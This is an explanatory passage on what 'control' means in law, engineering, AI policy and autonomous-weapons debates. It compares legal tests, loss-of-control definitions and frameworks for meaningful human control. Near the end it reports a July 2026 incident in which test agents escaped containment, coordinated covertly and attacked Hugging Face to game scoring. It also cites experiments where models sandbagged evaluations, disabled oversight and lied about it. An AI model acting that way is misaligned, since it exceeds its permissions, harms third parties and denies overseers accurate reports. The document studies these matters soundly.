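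The court accepted this as possession. It required the salvor to have located the wreck, to have live images of it, to have placed a robot nearby that could handle objects there, and to intend to exercise control. The court called this "telepossession" and barred the salvor's competitors from the site.

Live images and a robotic arm correspond to the sensor and the actuator in a control loop. The court wanted proof of both because salvage law rewards whoever has actually taken charge of a wreck. It could not have used a right to control as the test, because the parties were disputing who had that right.

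### The "controller" of personal data

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a "controller" is the person or organisation that, alone or jointly with others, "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. A "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. Suppose a gym hires a software firm to store its members' records and send them reminders. The gym is the controller because it decided why to collect the records and what to do with them. The software firm is the processor, although it does all the processing and chooses many of the technical details. If the firm starts using the records to sell its own products, it becomes a controller for that use.

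A party can be a controller of data it cannot see. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that Facebook and the operator of a Facebook fan page were joint controllers of data about the page's visitors. The operator received only anonymous statistics, but it had set up the page and chosen some of the criteria for compiling them.

Engineers and data-protection lawyers can therefore use the word "controller" for opposite roles in a system. In a cruise control, engineers call the small computer that works the throttle the controller, but the driver who sets the speed has the role closest to a data controller's. An engineer who reads in a contract that the gym is "the controller" may think the term refers to the gym's software.

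The regulation's purpose again explains the choice of test. Controllers have the main duties to the people whose data they use, and those people need somebody who can be made to change or stop the processing. A test based on who runs the servers would often lead them to a contractor that has no say in the processing.

### Can software be an agent?

Technology companies now sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel or buying groceries with little supervision. Agency law might seem to apply to them, since they share a name and many problems with human agents. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user needs to know what the program may do without asking, what it must report, whether it can hand work to other programs,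 and whose interests it serves. Agency law has rules on each of these matters for human agents.

Other scholars start from employment. Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a "labor model" of corporate liability, under which companies would answer for their algorithms much as they do for their employees. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt quotes, argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. On this view, if a shop must pay when its employee misleads a customer, it should also have to pay when its chatbot does.

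The main legal objection to treating software as an agent is that agency requires two persons who consent. DeMott wrote about twenty years ago that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. She considered it an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or fax machine. Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, reach the same conclusion about current AI agents. They add that agency law relies on the threat of lawsuits, lost pay and prosecution to discipline people, and that software is not aware of such threats.

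If the law treats a program as a tool, its user can still be liable for what it does, and may be bound more tightly by the contracts it makes than an employer would be by an employee's. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was on a "frolic", a private errand outside the job. DeMott points out that this excuse is not available for a malfunctioning program, even if neither its designer nor its user expected the malfunction. For accidents, however, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself, whereas the owner of a tool is usually liable only for its own carelessness. Treating the program as an employee would remove this difference, but a court would have to find that the program committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. The analogy could work only after somebody set a standard of care for programs.

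One answer would be to give some AI systems legal personality, a possibility the Law Commission of England and Wales raised, without recommending it, in a July 2025 discussion paper. Desai and Riedl warn against this because companies could use it to shield themselves from liability. They cite a 2024 Canadian case in which an Air Canada chatbot had wrongly offered a passenger a discount. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. Even if the chatbot had been an agent, agency law exists largely to hold principals responsible for what their agents tell other people.

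Desai and Riedl propose using agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Human agents can hide information from a principal or exceed a spending limit. To prevent the same problems with AI agents, developers can build software that reports what it does, and a seller's computer system can reject an order that the buyer's program has no permission to place. Desai and Riedl would also train AI agents to respect the duty of loyalty. Kolt is less confident about monitoring. He agrees that developers can make AI agents keep detailed records, but the agents work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary supervision, and their written reasoning may not reflect how they reached a decision. Both views could be right, since a seller can check a price automatically, but nobody has a comparable test for disloyal advice.

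Kolt also warns that if companies are liable only for programs they control, they can reduce their liability by controlling less. He suggests looking instead at each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A developer that chose not to install a stop button would then remain liable, because it could have installed one.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The provision began as Assembly Bill 316. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced its signing that October. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition narrow.

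The section removes a defence but does not create a new ground for suing. A claimant still has to establish the defendant's liability under existing law, and the defendant can still contest causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. According to a machine-generated summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defendants may also offer evidence that other parties were at fault. A company can no longer argue that "the AI did it by itself", but it may use some of the same facts to show that the AI's behaviour was unforeseeable. The section bars the defence whether or not the company had control, so a company cannot regain the defence by giving up control.

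### One accident under three tests

Suppose a supermarket hires a delivery company whose robots travel along pavements. The supermarket chooses each address and delivery time. The delivery company sets the robots' routes, top speed and braking distance. One of its employees watches twelve robots on a screen and can stop any of them. The supermarket also owns 40% of the delivery company and can appoint most of its directors, but it has never interfered in its business. A robot swerves around a bin and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks her wrist. An alert reaches the employee's screen two seconds after the impact.

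These facts are invented, and two of the tests below come from areas of law unrelated to street accidents. Applying the tests to the same facts shows how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Who had control? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Right to control the manner and means of the work | The delivery company | It decided how the robots travelled, while the supermarket chose only where and when |
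| Possession of power over management and policies | The supermarket | It could appoint most of the delivery company's directors, although it had never used that power |
| Effective control of the particular operation | Probably nobody | Software planned the swerve, and no person directed it or could have stopped it in time |

The delivery company could challenge the third answer by saying that it only equipped the robot and sent it out, much as the United States equipped the contras. The pedestrian could reply that whoever programs a robot directs it in far more detail than any government directs a rebel group. Her argument is good if the software's rules made the swerve predictable, but weaker if the robot had learned to steer from examples and nobody could have predicted what it would do at that bin.

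In practice, she might not need to prove that anyone controlled the robot. She could sue the delivery company for its own carelessness, such as letting the robot go too fast on a crowded pavement, or the manufacturer over a defect. In California, neither company could defend itself by arguing that the robot acted autonomously, but both could argue that the swerve was unforeseeable.

The supermarket had legal control of the delivery company through votes it had not cast. An engineer would not call this a control loop, because the supermarket measured and corrected nothing. The robot's computer did run a control loop, reading its sensors and adjusting the wheels many times a second, but it had no legal control because it could not hold a right or owe a duty. If the employee had taken over with a joystick, she would have closed the loop herself, but her employer would still have had the right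 to control how she steered.

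## What do people mean when they say that AI is out of control?

A newspaper headline about the delivery robot's accident might say that the robot was "out of control". In everyday English, this can mean that nobody is steering something, as when a car skids on ice, or that a machine is steering itself, as when it turns on its maker. People who say that AI is out of control may mean either, but novels, plays and films have mostly portrayed the second.

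### The machine that escapes its maker

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student builds a living creature and runs away from it on the night it wakes. The creature later kills his brother, his friend and his wife. The people in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) have destroyed most of their machines because a scholar persuaded them that machines would evolve and come to rule humanity. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are artificial workers who rebel and kill every human except one.

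In the novel *Erewhon*, the machines never take control, as a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out. But the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited it the one time he wrote about machines taking control, in a piece published after his death.

Writers on technology have described less dramatic versions of the problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener warned about machines that act too fast for people to interfere. He argued that anyone who starts such a machine should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Wiener liked to illustrate this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Like the cruise control, Wiener's machine pursues whatever goal somebody has set. Its operators lose control without any rebellion,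 because they find out too late that they set the wrong goal.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), whose subtitle includes the phrase "Technics-out-of-Control", the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people adjust their aims to suit the large technical systems they depend on, until the available means determine the ends. He called this "reverse adaptation". He did not think that machines had wills of their own. Reverse adaptation can happen even when every machine works properly and its operator can switch it off.

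### Killer robots and obedient robots

The image of the rebellious machine entered arms control in 2013, when a coalition of advocacy groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign popularized "killer robots" as the name for the talks on autonomous weapons, though the phrase brings to mind Čapek's robots more than a weapon like the radar-hunting Harpy.

It isn't clear how much the name helped. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, describes how a label can put an issue on the political agenda or keep it off. It mentions an argument that campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by emphasising the injuries those weapons inflict, and that this framing worked less well against killer robots. One possible reason is that the earlier campaigners could point to people already maimed by mines, while opponents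 of killer robots were mostly warning about the future.

Judges use the word "robot" in almost the opposite sense. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo (2016) searched the headnotes of American cases (short summaries written by lawyers) for "robot" and related words, looking for decisions about people rather than actual robots. An Alabama court, for example, wrote in 1973 that a trial judge is a human being, "not an automaton or a robot". Other courts distrusted witnesses whose testimony seemed robotic. Calo also cites a 1950 Missouri decision for the idea that a person who acts under another's robotic control may escape punishment.

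The robot in these cases is a machine that looks and acts like a person but has no discretion. Someone else controls it completely, so whoever gave the orders is responsible for what it does. Calo objects that judges tend to use the metaphor when they deny that a person had any agency, and that this person often belongs to a group that society already marginalises. Calo also considers the metaphor outdated, because newer robots can act in ways that their programmers did not foresee.

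Many current AI systems follow most instructions but occasionally do something nobody asked for. They fit neither the campaigners' idea of a robot that obeys nobody nor the judges' idea of one that obeys perfectly.

### Does the image change people's opinions?

Calo cites an experiment on how metaphors affect policy views. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave 485 people a description of rising crime in an imaginary city. Among those who read that crime was a "virus infecting the city", 56% recommended more law enforcement rather than social reform, compared with 74% of those who read that it was a "wild beast preying on the city". The Institute for Law & AI points out that most people in both groups chose enforcement, so the metaphor changed only the size of that majority. Even that effect may be fragile, because Gerard Steen and colleagues found no effect of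 the metaphor in four follow-up experiments in 2014, which added a version of the text without a metaphor for comparison.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018), in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons and the films they had seen. Those who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons. This is only a correlation, and people who dislike the idea of armed robots may differ from others in many ways besides what they watch. But Young and Carpenter also reminded some respondents of such films before asking for their views, and the reminder strengthened the link among the keenest science fiction viewers.

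Public opinion about autonomous weapons also depends on circumstances. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two survey experiments with Americans. Respondents were more supportive of developing the weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more supportive of using them if doing so would protect American troops.

Less colourful words can also affect how people judge a system. Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) varied the name of a decision-making system in two studies with 397 and 622 participants, using terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The name affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. A pollster who asks about "AI" may therefore get different answers from one who asks about "computer programs" that do the same job.

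Polls on control also don't all measure the same thing. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that 55% of American adults and 57% of AI experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

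Pew's 55% would include a patient who wants to refuse a diagnosis made by software, even if she had never worried about a machine uprising. The institute's figure is about whether anyone could restrain a future system, and it combines people who would accept such a system under certain conditions with people who never would. Neither figure measures how many Americans believe AI is out of control now.

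### Three official definitions

The usual term in official documents is "loss of control". An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls the term "poorly defined to date" and says it covers a "very wide spectrum" of events. Even a chatbot getting around one of its own restrictions would technically count.

The narrowest of three prominent definitions comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks published in February 2026. Under that definition, people lose control when general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The 2025 edition had required only that there be "no clear path" to regaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a paper on emergency planning, adopts the 2026 wording because that wording excludes everything short of a catastrophe.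 The wording also distinguishes between events that people could recover from at great cost and events they could not reverse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In an active scenario, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight. This would require a system that is able to undermine oversight, tends to do so, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity. In a passive scenario, people come to rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their control weakens, which is close to what Winner described in 1977. The report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind.

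The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks and defines it as the risk from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition resembles the engineer's controllability because it concerns what people are able to do. It doesn't require the loss to be permanent or hard to reverse.

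The chapter's glossary defines words as ordinary as "appropriate" and "including", but not "control". Elsewhere the chapter uses the word in other senses: organisational, where an outside evaluator must be free from the company's control; engineering, where a model may be able to control physical systems; and statistical, where researchers may control for confounding variables.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of critical safety incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law also covers the risk of a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if a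 single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 defines "deploy" and "property" but not "control". It also uses the word in the company-law sense, for a person who controls an affiliated business. The phrase "developer or user" adds a difficulty because the two may want different things. A model that refuses to help a criminal is arguably evading its user's control, although its developer trained it to refuse. The statute's high threshold for harm should exclude such cases, but it does not settle whose control matters.

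Three invented cases show how far apart the definitions are. Assume that each involves a model large enough for SB 53 to cover.

| Case | International report | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model leaves its test environment, and staff shut it down the next day. Nobody is hurt. | No, because recovery was easy | Perhaps, because staff could not direct it for a day | No, because nobody was hurt |
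| A model that drives a lorry ignores a command to stop and injures a cyclist. Staff then switch it off. | No, because recovery was easy | Yes, if it could not reliably be stopped | Yes |
| A model copies itself to computers that nobody can find, and does no harm. | Yes | Yes | No, because nobody was hurt |

The last column covers only "loss of control" incidents. SB 53 has a separate category for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. That category requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe, but not an injury.

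Researchers have proposed broader definitions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) builds on four types of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described in 2020. He illustrated them with a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under what the 2026 paper calls intention-based control, the car tries to work out why the passenger wants to stop and may drive to the nearest toilet if it thinks the passenger needs one. Under delegated control, it decides what is best for the passenger without waiting for a command.

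The paper counts a failure of implicit or intention-based control as a loss of control. Such a failure occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. By this definition, an unpredictable system is out of control even if it is harmless and easy to switch off. However, the paper's review of evidence covers only systems that seek power.

### Setting and getting goals

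Chin and colleagues object that most of this literature discusses how people might lose control without first establishing what control is. One definition they quote refers to situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an AI. Readers can't tell when oversight has failed unless they know how much constraint is adequate and what it is for.

Their own definition uses two terms: an entity is a person or group with goals, and a system is whatever the entity uses to reach them. A parcel company's system, for example, includes lorries, drivers, bonuses and schedules. They sum up being in control as the ability to "set and get goals". A goal doesn't count if it would come about anyway, like the sunrise, or if it depends on luck, like winning the lottery without cheating.

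An entity needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set goals and change them when they fail. Its system must have a working control loop, with sensing, decision-making and intervention. The system also needs enough different responses to handle the disturbances it faces (the "requisite variety" of Ashby's law). Finally, the parts of the system must pursue goals that fit its overall goal; a parcel company, for example, needs drivers who want to arrive on time.

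Chin and colleagues express the basic idea as a function, f(g, s), which returns "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the system s can reliably reach it. An entity is in control of a particular goal if at least one system available to it gives a "yes". It is in control in general if every combination of goal and system it chooses gives a "yes".

Control can also exist at one level and not at another. One hierarchy of goals runs from ideals at the top through strategic and tactical goals to operational ones. A parcel company controls where its drivers go but not each turn of the wheel, and a shepherd can move a flock without controlling every sheep. Control also depends on whether "humans" means an individual, an organised group or humanity. The statement "humans have lost control" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker explains which humans have lost control of what.

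People can lose control without an AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of Klarna, a payments company that used an AI assistant to do the work of about 700 customer service agents. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations and resolved routine questions in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. It did much worse on unusual cases. Service deteriorated, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again. Klarna had given up some of the variety of responses it needed to satisfy its customers, but the AI had not taken control of the company.

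By this standard, losing control is common. Chin and colleagues accept this, giving the examples of people who miss trains and governments that lose elections. A definition this broad helps a company like Klarna find the part of its system that failed. It is less useful for deciding when a regulator should step in, because it doesn't distinguish a missed train from a catastrophe.

The definition also works poorly for people who lower their expectations. Suppose a village gets all its food through an AI service, and over the years its residents stop wanting anything the service doesn't offer. They reach every goal they set, so the function always returns "yes", although Winner would clearly see reverse adaptation. Chin and colleagues could answer that losing the ability to set goals in some area is itself a loss of control. But then somebody has to decide which goals the villagers should still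 be able to set, and the definition doesn't specify which ones.

It also has little to do with authority. A burglar who plans break-ins and reliably carries them out is in control, even though break-ins are illegal. When two entities want incompatible things, each may be in control of some goals and not others. Chin and colleagues leave strategic interaction between several such entities to future work.

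### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 involved all three meanings of control at once. The computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, were attacked between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a large group of its AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities, and moved to contain them. OpenAI published its account the following month in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

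METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

An engineer would see at least two failures. Containment failed when agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with each other and a test reached a real company's systems. Monitoring also failed, since OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it had ended. Being able to stop the agents was of little use during the attack if nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to stop them.

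METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers. This resembles what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing what its developers intended. Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine fits that behaviour better than Čapek's rebellion does.

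The break-in gave the agents no legal authority or responsibility. OpenAI ran the test and still had the authority to change or end it, and the agents could not answer for the break-in in its place. Whether OpenAI owes anyone damages is a separate question, which depends on what it should have foreseen and which precautions it took. In a California court, it could not simply blame the agents' autonomy. In September, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the company's part in the breach.

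The headlines concentrated on the agents. *Fortune*'s headline referred to a "rogue AI attack" and named OpenAI only as one of the publishers of the reports. The news agency AFP wrote "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report", which doesn't mention the company running them. Both headlines described something that happened, and hundreds of agents acting together was news. But a reader who saw only AFP's headline could have thought that the agents belonged to nobody.

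Whether this incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. By the international report's definition it was not, assuming that OpenAI's containment worked, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The EU code's wording fits better, because for some days OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing and so could not reliably direct them. Under SB 53, it would be a "loss of control" incident only if somebody was hurt. On Chin and colleagues' account, OpenAI failed to achieve one operational goal, a contained test, and Hugging Face failed to achieve another, keeping intruders out.

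The incident also makes part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* look dated. The report said in February that current systems did not pose immediate loss-of-control risks, and that researchers had seen the relevant behaviours only in rudimentary forms in the laboratory. Five months later, hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company. But they had not shown that they could survive a determined attempt to shut them down, which the report's scenarios would also require.

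### What the image distorts and what it captures

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an AI system could cause a disaster without being conscious or hostile. Almost any task might give it a reason to acquire more resources or keep running. People who picture a hostile machine tend to ask about its mind, but the paper recommends asking instead what the system's objectives are, which actions it can take, how reliably people can evaluate it, and whether they can intervene in practice. A catastrophe may also begin with people who misuse a system that works as intended, or with companies that deploy one too early because their competitors might.

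Stories also tend to have a moment of escape, when the maker loses control all at once. *Signals in the Noise* treats loss of control as a matter of degree that can build up through drift and dependency. It cites warning levels from 0 to 5 in an example from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation. Someone waiting for a dramatic breakout could miss a gradual loss of control, or mistake a contained failure for the end of human control. Chin and colleagues mention some critics' argument that people never had control of technology and so cannot lose it.

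Some AI models behave differently when they are being measured, which the image of a runaway machine captures better than an ordinary control loop does. "Disturbance" is a good word for a hill that slows a car down, but it is too weak for this behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In others, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. These results don't show that the models are conscious or resent their developers, but they do mean that measurements may be least reliable when the people overseeing a model most need them.

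People who worry about a runaway machine are asking whether anybody will be able to stop it in time, and settling every question of legal liability would not answer that. Responsibility is usually assigned after the harm, and this works best when money can repair the loss and the courts are still functioning. Knowing that OpenAI was responsible for its agents did not stop them in July. Confusingly, "AI control" is also the name of a research programme, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls nascent, on safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them.

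## Where did "meaningful human control" come from, and how has it been defined?

In the 2013 paper that introduced the phrase, Article 36 set three conditions for meaningful human control over an individual attack. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) summarises them. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for choosing a particular target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

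### Attacks or weapons

The words "over individual attacks" had a legal purpose. In an April 2016 background paper, Article 36 pointed out that the laws of war place duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must check that the target is military, weigh the expected military advantage against the risk to civilians, and call off the attack if necessary. A machine can search for the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, but only people have duties under these laws. Article 36 concluded that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

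One attack can involve several explosions and several targets, so it isn't always obvious where it ends. Article 36 insisted on human control over each attack partly because it feared that autonomous weapons would encourage armies to define an attack more broadly. If a commander could treat a month-long search of a province as a single attack, one legal judgement at the start would cover every strike in it, including some that would be unlawful on their own.

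Others soon used the phrase but changed what humans were meant to control. UNIDIR noticed the change in 2014, and in 2015 an open letter from AI researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Roff and Moyes's 2016 briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, listed "Meaningful human control over what?" as its first open question. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described a draft text as requiring human judgement and control "with regard to LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems).

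The object of control matters because control over one does not guarantee control over the other. A Harpy's crew, for example, choose where and when the weapon searches but have much less control over when it picks a radar and dives.

### Definitions based on practice

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, published a demanding test in May 2014. A commander had to be fully aware of the target area, be able to react to any change there, have time to think about the target and the likely harm, and have a way to stop the attack quickly.

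Horowitz and Scharre objected that few weapons in history would meet the standard. Soldiers have attacked without a full view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and they could not recall a stone once it was launched. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on information from sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. At least 30 countries also had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without a human decision on each shot, though people supervised these systems and could switch them off.

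Horowitz and Scharre thought people had meaningful control in all these cases, and they looked for what the cases had in common. Their definition has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

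The definition excludes someone who fires whenever a light comes on, because that person acts without knowing anything about the attack. It doesn't require anyone to be able to stop the weapon after launch. It also doesn't require each person to know everything. A pilot can rely on the colleagues who chose the target, as long as those colleagues are accountable for that choice.

Horowitz and Scharre built their definition from accepted weapons because, they argued, a definition that almost no weapon has ever met cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy. A critic could object that their approach will tend to approve whatever armies already do. They left open whether meaningful human control should be a new rule of war or only a way of ensuring that people follow the existing ones. In either case, they thought a definition had to address legal accountability, moral responsibility,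 and weapons that are dangerous when they malfunction. To illustrate the problem of legal accountability, they cited the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the 2003 Iraq war. Its operators had not chosen to attack friendly aircraft, so it was possible that nobody would be held responsible.

Roff and Moyes began with technology in general. Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes was Article 36's managing partner. They proposed four elements that increase human control:

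- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A person acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible.
- Somebody is accountable to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes wanted people to apply these elements before, during and after the use of a weapon in war, so control starts with designers, buyers and trainers and continues with investigators. They did not propose a minimum for each element. They considered where to draw the line a political decision, and offered the list as a tool for making it.

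Article 36's background paper, which draws on the same work, explains why time and area matter. Information about a place goes out of date as people enter and leave it. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates for longer or over a larger area is therefore less predictable, and its user has less control. A large area of open sea may still be easier to understand than a small area of land.

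The third element is less strict than it sounds, because a machine may stop the process as long as a person starts it. Roff and Moyes accepted that some systems work faster than any person, and wrote that the intervention could come from "another system, process, or human". What counts as timely could range from picoseconds to days.

Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, approached the problem by asking what the person is there to do. They identified three roles:

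- As a fail-safe actor, the person helps to prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm to them.
- As an accountability attractor, the person makes it possible to assign legal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law.
- As a moral agency enactor, the person ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, takes decisions about people's lives and property.

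A fail-safe actor needs time, a working display and enough scepticism to question the machine, while an accountability attractor needs knowledge and authority, because blaming someone who had neither would be unfair. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubted that one level of control would suit every weapon. They proposed a strict default, under which people choose or approve targets, with looser control only where states agree on an exception. One exception might be a gun that defends a ship against missiles, where people would need only enough time to veto its action.

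### Tracking and tracing

In a 2018 article, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based a definition of meaningful human control on a theory of moral responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had developed the theory in the 1990s to explain how people can be responsible for actions they could not have avoided. It distinguishes regulative control, which is the ability to do one thing or another, from guidance control, which a person has when they bring about what actually happens in the right way, even if nothing else could have happened.

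Fischer illustrated the difference with a driving instructor's car that has two sets of controls. Suppose a learner turns right. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have taken over and turned right. She could not have made the car go left, so she lacks regulative control. But she steers it to the right for her own reasons and without interference, so she has guidance control.

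Guidance control has two conditions. First, the action must come from a process that responds to reasons. A woman who walks to a shop for milk meets this condition if she would turn back on learning that her house was on fire. A sleepwalker would not meet it. She doesn't have to respond to every good reason, but she must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand and be able to act on some of them. Second, the process must be the person's own, which means roughly that she sees herself as the source of her actions and as a fair target for praise or blame.

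Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended these conditions from one person's mind to a whole system of people and machines. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it might have, and that others can legitimately hold them responsible for it.

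Cruise control does not track reasons in this sense, because it would hold its set speed past a school. The driver would want to slow down there to keep the children safe, and the device alone cannot respond to that reason. The car and driver together can, if the driver is paying attention and brakes. The definition doesn't require the response to come from a human, so a car that recognised the school and slowed down by itself would also track the driver's reason.

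The definitions differ in scope as well as strictness:

| Definition | What do people control? | Who has control? | When? | What would fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | The use of a weapon | Operators and commanders, supported by designers and trainers | Mainly when they decide to use it | Firing on a signal, without enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful |
| Roff and Moyes | Attacks, through the wider system that produces them | Users, commanders, developers and their organisations | Before, during and after use | A long search based on old information, with no way to intervene |
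| Amoroso and Tamburrini | The weapon's selection and engagement of targets | People able to perform all three roles | Before and during an attack, with accountability afterwards | An attack that nobody could stop, answer for or morally decide on |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The conduct of a system of people and machines | Anyone in its design or use whose reasons are relevant | At no fixed moment | A system that cannot respond to a reason to hold fire, or that nobody properly understood |

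### One strike under four definitions

In an invented case, a major launches a flying weapon at six in the morning to search 100 square kilometres of farmland for enemy howitzers. It recognises them with a camera and attacks without human approval. Scouts reported the evening before that all the farmers had left. The major has trained on the weapon and knows from its tests that it occasionally mistakes long farm machinery for a gun. She accepts that risk because she believes nobody is there. Enemy jamming prevents her from contacting the weapon after launch. At half past eight, a farmer comes back with a tractor and a seed drill, and the weapon kills him.

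This case probably meets Horowitz and Scharre's definition, because the major made a conscious decision, understood the weapon and had a recent report on the area. It doesn't count against her that she couldn't call the weapon back. The report is her weak point, because it was arguably too old to support a search lasting into mid-morning.

Under Roff and Moyes's elements, the case that the major had control is much weaker. Her information was accurate at six but not at half past eight, and neither she nor another system could intervene in between. If she had sent the weapon to one field for ten minutes, she might have had enough control.

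The strike would fail Amoroso and Tamburrini's test, which requires humans to fill all three roles. The major was an accountability attractor, since she knew the risk and made the decision, but nobody could act as a fail-safe after launch. Whether the major exercised moral agency is open to dispute, because she decided that howitzers in the area should be destroyed, but nobody decided anything about the farmer or his tractor.

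It would also fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition. The conduct can be traced to the major, but the weapon did not track her reasons. She would have held fire if she had known a civilian was there, and the weapon could not respond to his presence.

Now suppose the weapon has an additional sensor that reliably detects civilians and calls off the attack, while jamming still prevents the major from intervening. The weapon now tracks the reason that mattered, and the sensor could count as the "other system" that Roff and Moyes allow to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still find no human fail-safe. Even if the sensor saved the farmer, software would have made the decision, which wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a person must make it.

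### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

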